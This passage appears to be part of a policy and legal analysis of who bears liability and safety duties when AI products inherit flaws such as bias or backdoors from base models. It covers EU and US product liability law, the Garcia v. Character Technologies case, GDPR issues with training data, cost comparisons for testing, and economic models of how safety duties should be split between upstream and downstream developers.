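The recruitment firm can compare its product with the untouched base model, but this may not work for the X-ray software. A base imaging model may only extract features and not give a diagnosis, so it would have no detection rate to compare. An expert would then have to fine-tune the base model again on more balanced images and see whether the gap remained. The other side could object that the new run used different settings or a different random seed, and the experiments on cognitive biases show that this objection can be reasonable.

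Both sides may also be partly right. The base model could have extracted less useful features for Black patients, and the X-ray company could have made this worse with its hospital data. The Directive has no rule for dividing the cost in that case.

### Recovering the money from the supplier

If the patient collects €300,000 from the X-ray company, the company can seek reimbursement from the developer under national law. The Directive forbids contracts that reduce what an injured person receives, so a €50,000 cap in the licence has no effect on the patient's claim. The cap may still limit what the X-ray company gets back from the developer.

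A special rule lets a product maker agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from a software supplier that qualifies as a microenterprise or small enterprise. This could protect a start-up that licenses a specialised imaging model. For large developers, national law determines whether such a waiver is valid.

Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their contracts give them the information they would need to defend a claim. For an inherited flaw, this would include the exact model version, its test results by group and the right to have an expert examine the model. If a company waits until a patient sues to ask for these, the supplier will have a strong incentive to refuse. Reed Smith also recommends reviewing insurance, which may be the only realistic source of money for a firm that built on free weights.

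### The United States

American product liability is mostly state law that judges have developed. Under the component-parts doctrine, the supplier of a component is not liable merely because somebody built it into a dangerous product. In the version that many courts follow, a claimant can hold the supplier liable by proving that the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The claimant can also do so by proving that the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, and that this integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

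A developer of a general-purpose model would argue that its model is like a raw material with thousands of uses. If the recruitment firm downloaded the weights without contacting the developer, the developer did not participate in the integration. The supplier of the X-ray model is more exposed to liability, especially if its engineers helped with the fine-tuning. A model designed to read X-rays could also be defective in itself if it works less well on Black patients.

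The best-known ruling on a supplier of an underlying language model is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the app. On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed, including one against Google as a component manufacturer. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet.

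Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, substantially participated in integrating its models into the app, and supplied the cloud computing it ran on. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* notes that Google disputed that the app contained any of its proprietary parts and that it had taken part in any integration. At this stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Google's spokesperson said the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it.

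In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman fears that the ruling could make any company that supplies a language model strictly liable for what others build with it. Developers might then stop letting others customise their models. But the allegations against Google went well beyond supplying a model. A developer that only published weights could distinguish its case quite easily, unless the claimant proved that the model itself was defective.

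The judge also treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, and not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Goldman considers this distinction unworkable. It would matter a good deal for inherited flaws, many of which are in what the model writes. A court that followed the ruling might accept a claim about a missing safeguard but reject one about a false statement the model had learned to make.

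The ruling also addressed what an upstream developer knew. Garcia cited Google's 2021 decision not to release the model, which came after employees warned that users might read too much meaning into its text. The judge held that this could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective, and let a claim of aiding and abetting proceed. Goldman objects that the judge could not yet consider what either company had done since then to address the concern. Internal warnings can therefore become evidence against the developer, which could discourage some companies from writing them down, although ignoring a known flaw would be even riskier.

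No court tested the allegations. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that the companies also agreed to settle suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court documents did not disclose the terms. Other judges may follow the 2025 ruling, but it does not bind them.

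Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue about causation and about other people's share of the fault. The X-ray company could not argue that its software acted on its own, but it could blame the licensed model, and the model's developer could blame the fine-tuning.

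A 2024 Colorado law gave both developers and users of AI systems a duty of care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring. As passed, the law left enforcement to the state's attorney general, so it gave rejected applicants no new right to sue. In 2025, lawmakers postponed the date it would take effect.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Its effect on inherited flaws would depend on whether a model still counted as the original developer's after another company had fine-tuned it.

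### When the training data was unlawful

A base model can also cause legal trouble because of how its developer obtained the training data. Suppose the developer of the recruitment firm's base model collected millions of CVs from websites without a lawful basis under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The firm had no part in this, and its tool might rank applicants fairly.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, considered this situation in Opinion 28/2024. The opinion guides the authorities but is not a law. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain it through ordinary questions.

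The GDPR does not apply to the firm's use of the model if the model is anonymous and that use involves no personal data. The firm's tool processes applicants' CVs, so the GDPR applies to that processing whether or not the model is anonymous. But if the base model is anonymous, the developer's earlier breach should not make the firm's processing unlawful.

If the model still contains personal data, the firm should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it unlawfully. The board mentions checking where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The depth of the assessment depends on the risk to the people whose data the model contains. For a hiring tool, the firm should at least read the public summary of training content, search for decisions against the developer, ask about any gaps and keep the answers. It can also test whether the model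 reproduces real people's addresses or employment histories.

The assessment is hard to carry out because the firm may have to rely on the developer's account of where the data came from, and the developer of an open-weight model may not reply. But a firm that skipped the assessment would have trouble showing that its own use was lawful. In serious cases, an authority could order the developer to delete the model, but the firm would still have its copy and would have to decide whether it could lawfully keep using that copy.

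People whose data a company processes unlawfully can claim compensation under the GDPR, including for distress. The new product liability rules leave this right unchanged. A company involved in the processing can avoid paying if it proves it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm. Someone whose old CV appeared in the tool's output would have a claim against the firm as well as the developer, and the firm's record of what it checked would be an important part of its defence.

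## Where should the duties sit?

Lawmakers could put most of the duties on the downstream developer, as US medical device law does, put most of them on the upstream developer, or divide them between the two. The choice depends largely on who can find a flaw most cheaply and who has a reason to look for it.

### The case for upstream duties

An upstream developer can test a base model once and correct it for every later user. It also usually has the training data, which some repairs require. Brown cites a 2022 open letter in which European civil society groups warned that several hundred applications could inherit a failure in one general-purpose system. They argued that putting all the obligations on downstream companies would make these systems less safe, because those companies tend to lack the skills and access to change them.

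To estimate the saving, suppose 1,000 firms build on one base model. A thorough general test of that model, covering backdoors and bias in common tasks, costs €100,000. Testing one finished product in its own setting costs €20,000.

| Who tests | General tests | Product tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm does both | €100 million | €20 million | €120 million |
| The upstream developer does the general test, and each firm tests its own product | €0.1 million | €20 million | €20.1 million |
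| Only the upstream developer tests | €0.1 million | None | €0.1 million |

Doing the general test once saves €99.9 million, and the upstream developer could recover its cost by charging each firm €100.

The last row looks cheapest only because the table leaves out harm. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 products have a flaw that appears only in their own setting, and each of these flaws does €500,000 of harm. If product tests catch 60% of them, they prevent €30 million of harm for €20 million. In general, a product test is worth its cost if

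chance of a flaw × chance of catching it × harm > cost of the test

Here the left side is 0.1 × 0.6 × €500,000, or €30,000 per firm. If only 5% of products had such a flaw, the left side would be €15,000 and the test would cost more than it saved. The recruitment firm may also skip a worthwhile test, because it pays for the test while rejected applicants bear most of the harm.

If the upstream developer took over the product tests, it would need each firm's data and 1,000 different sets of test cases, so the saving from testing once would disappear.

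Relying on one general test is also risky. If the test has an 80% chance of finding a flaw, there is a 20% chance that all 1,000 products keep it. Ten firms that each had a 30% chance of finding it would together have a 97% chance, provided their tests were independent and whoever found the flaw told the others. Firms that all run the same public benchmark would do much worse.

### The case for downstream duties

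The downstream developer chooses the use, so it can foresee harms that the upstream developer can't. A slightly lower score for texts that mention Tamil might not matter in a tool that sorts holiday reviews, but in a hiring tool it could keep an applicant from getting a job. The civil society groups accepted that companies closer to the final use are better placed to arrange human oversight, keep logs and test accuracy in that setting.

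A downstream duty also gives firms a reason to choose suppliers carefully and ask about their work, because the firms have to answer for it. In a summary of his research written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, David Gray Widder recalls that Nike at first disavowed responsibility for sweatshop conditions because a subcontractor ran the factories.

In the 1916 New York case *MacPherson v. Buick*, the court held that Buick could not sell a car without putting its component parts through "ordinary and simple tests". Brown uses the case to show that the party closest to the customer, here the car dealer, may be unable to deal with a risk. But Buick had bought the defective wheel from another company, so its position was closer to the recruitment firm's than to the base model developer's. The comparison with the recruitment firm works fairly well for a bias that paired CVs can reveal, but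 badly for a backdoor, which no ordinary and simple test would find.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why a company at the end of the chain may not know about a risk it is supposed to manage. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not realise they have created a risk. The risk may also come from a combination of components and appear only in use. The paper proposes keeping the company that uses the AI primarily responsible, but giving its suppliers duties in proportion to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

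### Developers who think it is someone else's job

A duty does little good if the people who must carry it out think it belongs to someone else. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems, including employees of eight companies, university researchers and open-source contributors. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they usually thought someone earlier or later in the chain should deal with it.

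People near the top of the supply chain placed responsibility on those further down. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels. He did not see how he could prevent the harm, since he hadn't made the gun.

An engineer who had built machine translation demonstrations from open-source components did not take full responsibility for the framework because he had not written it. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the client who deployed the service had final responsibility.

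A technical lead at a company making virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers kept him out of customer conversations, even though he worked close to the customer. But he worried about depending on Facebook's platform, which he didn't trust, and his company vetted its customers.

Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that people working on one part can ignore the details of the others. Modularity has been standard since the 1970s, but Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), argue that AI supply chains lack it. A bias in a base model can affect everything built on it, so an engineer who treats the model as a self-contained part may pass the bias on without checking for it. They call the result a "nobody's fault" environment,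 in which poor records make it hard to trace a failure and each company can plausibly blame another.

The interviews also help explain why many model cards are thin. Some teams left the cards and ethics assessments to contractors, and one participant said nobody had allocated him any time for responsible AI. Others thought they could not know thousands of customers well.

The sample was small and recruited partly through the researchers' contacts, and all but one of the participants identified as men. It shows how some developers reason, but not how common that reasoning is or how many flaws it lets through. More encouragingly, nearly half of the participants brought up privacy laws or similar rules, which suggests that a specific legal duty can become part of an engineer's normal work. One team had removed parts of its face-detection software that would have made it easy to adapt for identifying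 people. This made such use harder, although the team could not see or fully prevent it.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Putting a duty on one company can change how much work another does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game between an upstream and a downstream developer.

A regulator first announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both developers. The developers then agree how to split the revenue from the finished product. The upstream developer builds the base model to a safety level β₀, and the downstream developer raises the model's safety to a final level β₁. If either developer drops out, both earn nothing.

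In the simplest version, revenue is r times the final safety level. The upstream developer gets a share δ of it, and the downstream developer gets the rest. Each developer's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement is more expensive than the last. The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each developer.

upstream profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

downstream profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

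The downstream developer moves last, so the solution starts with its choice. With no floor, it adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁ to whatever safety level it receives, because adding more would cost more than it earned. The upstream developer can predict this, and its best choice is δr/2c₀.

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the revenue split is fixed at half each, both developers add 0.25 and the final safety level is 0.50.

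Suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.40 for the downstream developer only. This rule lowers the product's final safety from 0.50 to 0.40, even though the product already exceeded the floor. The upstream developer can stop doing any safety work because the law will make the downstream developer reach 0.40 alone. The upstream developer then loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, so its profit rises by 0.0125.

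The formulas give these results for several rules, with the revenue split still at half each:

| Safety floor | Upstream safety level | Final safety level | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40, downstream only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1, downstream only | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50, upstream only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
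| 0.50 upstream and 1 downstream | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With this split, a safety floor that applies only to the downstream developer reduces safety if it is set between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower floor has no effect, and one above 0.50 increases safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a harmful range exists in the simple game whenever both developers get some of the revenue. In their example, the floor is 0.49 and the developers can renegotiate the split. Safety falls to 0.49, the upstream developer takes about 88% of the revenue, and the downstream developer makes no profit.

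A strict safety floor for the downstream developer alone raises safety just as much as rules on both developers do, but it divides the gains differently. With that floor set at 1, the upstream developer does just enough safety work to keep its customer in business and takes all the profit, so any unexpected cost would drive the downstream developer out of the market.

With both floors, each developer earns more than it would with no rules. Promises alone would not achieve this, because once the upstream developer had reached 0.50, the downstream developer would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the promised 0.50. The law makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues also ran 49,686 simulated games in which the developers chose a level of performance as well as safety, and found the same two effects.

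The game assumes that safety is a single number which everyone can observe and the regulator can enforce. It also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, that fine-tuning never makes a model less safe, and that the two companies' safety work differs only in cost. Inherited flaws often violate these assumptions. The recruitment firm may be unable to remove a backdoor however much it spends, and its own fine-tuning might weaken a safeguard. The employer pays for the tool, and may not pay extra for fairness to the applicants it rejects.

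The backfiring result also fits free models poorly. If the upstream developer gets no share of the firm's revenue, δ is zero, and in the game the developer has no reason to invest in safety even without a rule, so a weak downstream floor can't reduce the developer's effort. The result applies better to rented models than to the open-weight model the recruitment firm downloaded. It is also theoretical, with no data from a real market.

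### Does it matter which company is liable?

Whether the duties fall on the base model's provider or the company that fine-tunes it may matter less than lawmakers expect if the two can bargain freely. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a model provider that becomes liable for accidents in its customers' products. Under the paper's assumptions, the provider raises its access fees to cover the liability, and neither safety investment nor profits change. This is partly because the provider and each customer negotiate the fee and the customer's safety spending together.

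The recruitment firm is unlikely to negotiate like this. If it rents a model, it probably has to accept standard terms, and if it downloads one, there is no fee to raise. Who is liable then affects how much each company spends on safety.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the principle, from Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can each reduce it, any that face no liability will tend to invest too little in prevention. The upstream developer can cheaply test the base model for a bias that would be inherited, and the downstream developer can cheaply test its own product, so this reasoning favours some liability for both.

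### Should regulators oversee fine-tuners directly?

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) address this question in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford. They focus mainly on dangers that downstream developers add, such as new capabilities or weakened safeguards, rather than flaws inherited from the base model. But a regulator would have to deal with the same thousands of companies in either case.

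The best argument for direct duties is that a regulator could act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the upstream developer. Without direct duties, an upstream developer could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the developer to do. Well-meaning firms would also know what the law requires of them. Even a light duty, such as registration, would let regulators see who is modifying which models.

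But duties on downstream developers would apply to a large and growing group. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI models went from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Compliance costs weigh most heavily on small firms, which might leave the market or ignore the rules and hope nobody checks. Many firms also lack the access or information to find the risks they would have to manage. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from a modified model, though they point out that the link between modification and harm is hard to prove.

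Regulating only upstream developers has its own problems. They can't predict every modification, and a developer held responsible for all of them may forbid fine-tuning or monitor its customers closely.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both upstream and downstream developers. Where the law already regulates upstream developers, it should require them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Regulators should watch for harm from modified models and impose direct duties on some downstream developers if the harm becomes serious enough.

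One sketch of duties for people who modify AI models would apply only if the model was already regulated and the person either knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way or had another reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. That person would have to register and show that the risk had not become unacceptable or that they had dealt with it.

The recruitment firm would probably have no duties under this test. If its fine-tuning accidentally weakened the model's refusal to guess applicants' religion, the firm would not have knowingly altered a safeguard. A warning from the upstream developer could change that by giving the firm a reason to suspect a problem. The test is sensible for catastrophic misuse, but it would leave ordinary bias in hiring to other laws.

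### Sharing the duties

Brown's 2023 framework for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, gives regulators four principles for dividing duties along a supply chain. Under these principles, different parties would be responsible for different tasks in the recruitment firm's case.

| Principle | What a regulator should ask | Answer for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What information can each party provide? | The upstream developer can describe the training data and its tests, and the employer can report who reached the shortlist |
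| Incentivisation | Who has a reason to address the risk, and how could the law create one? | The firm if it could lose customers, and the upstream developer if it faces a penalty or a loss of sales |
| Efficacy | Who can deal with the risk most effectively? | The upstream developer for the base model, and the firm for its own data and scoring |
| Accountability | What can contracts assign, and where do they fall short? | A contract can assign testing and repair, but a small firm may be unable to negotiate one |

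The framework is useful because it doesn't assume that one company is best at everything, but it gives no rule for cases where its principles conflict, such as when the party best able to repair a flaw has the least reason to do so. A regulator then has to create the incentive. Brown warns that publishing information does not ensure that anyone acts on it.

Contracts can be more precise than a general law, though the more powerful company usually writes them. The recruitment firm and its supplier could agree how quickly the supplier must investigate a report, and who pays for retesting. Widder and Nafus suggest that customers should routinely ask for model cards and evidence about training data, as buyers of physical goods often do. They also suggest letting later companies add to a card when they find a new bias, so that it becomes a shared record.

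Lawmakers can limit how much responsibility the stronger party in a contract signs away. Brown describes a 2023 US cybersecurity strategy that aimed to stop software makers from disclaiming all liability by contract, while protecting those that took reasonable steps to secure their products. A similar rule for base models could protect a developer that had tested for known kinds of bias and published the results. The effect would depend largely on how regulators defined reasonable testing, since a low standard would protect developers that had tested very little.

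### Open-weight developers, small firms and foreign suppliers

An open-weight developer can object that it has no way to supervise people it can't see. Williams and colleagues agree that many possible upstream duties are impractical for open models. For example, a developer can't monitor fine-tuning on other people's computers. But even without knowing that the recruitment firm exists, it can run general tests before release, publish the flaws it measured, warn which kinds of fine-tuning weaken its safeguards, and provide an address for reports.

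Cost is a better objection, at least for some developers. A €100,000 test is a small expense for a company that spends millions on training, but it could stop a university from releasing a model. If the law exempts non-commercial developers, someone else has to run the general test. A model hub or a public institute could test the most downloaded models and publish the results.

Small downstream firms have a similar complaint, since a €20,000 test could use up much of the profit from a new product. Exempting them would leave applicants less protected, because a firm with ten employees can sell a tool that ranks hundreds of thousands of people. Making the tests cheaper would be better. Williams and colleagues suggest that upstream developers provide or recommend benchmarks for testing modified models. Independent auditors, whom Brown expects to play a large part in British AI policy, could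 also use the same set of CVs to test many firms' tools. A duty based on how many people a tool affects would match the risk better than one based on the size of the firm's workforce.

Duties are harder to enforce when the developer is abroad. Brown expects that in many British cases the company using the AI will be in the UK but the developer will be outside UK regulators' reach. He suggests that regulators with the necessary powers could require the UK company to ensure that its upstream suppliers have carried out risk assessments. A foreign developer that wanted British customers would then have a commercial reason to cooperate.

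This gives the firm little leverage over a developer that releases its weights for free and earns nothing from the firm. The firm could choose another base model or run the general test itself, but running the test itself would bring back the repeated spending in the first row of the cost table. If 1,000 firms use the same model, they could avoid most of that spending by contributing €100 each to a shared test. They would not need the foreign developer's permission, because most such tests require only the weights.
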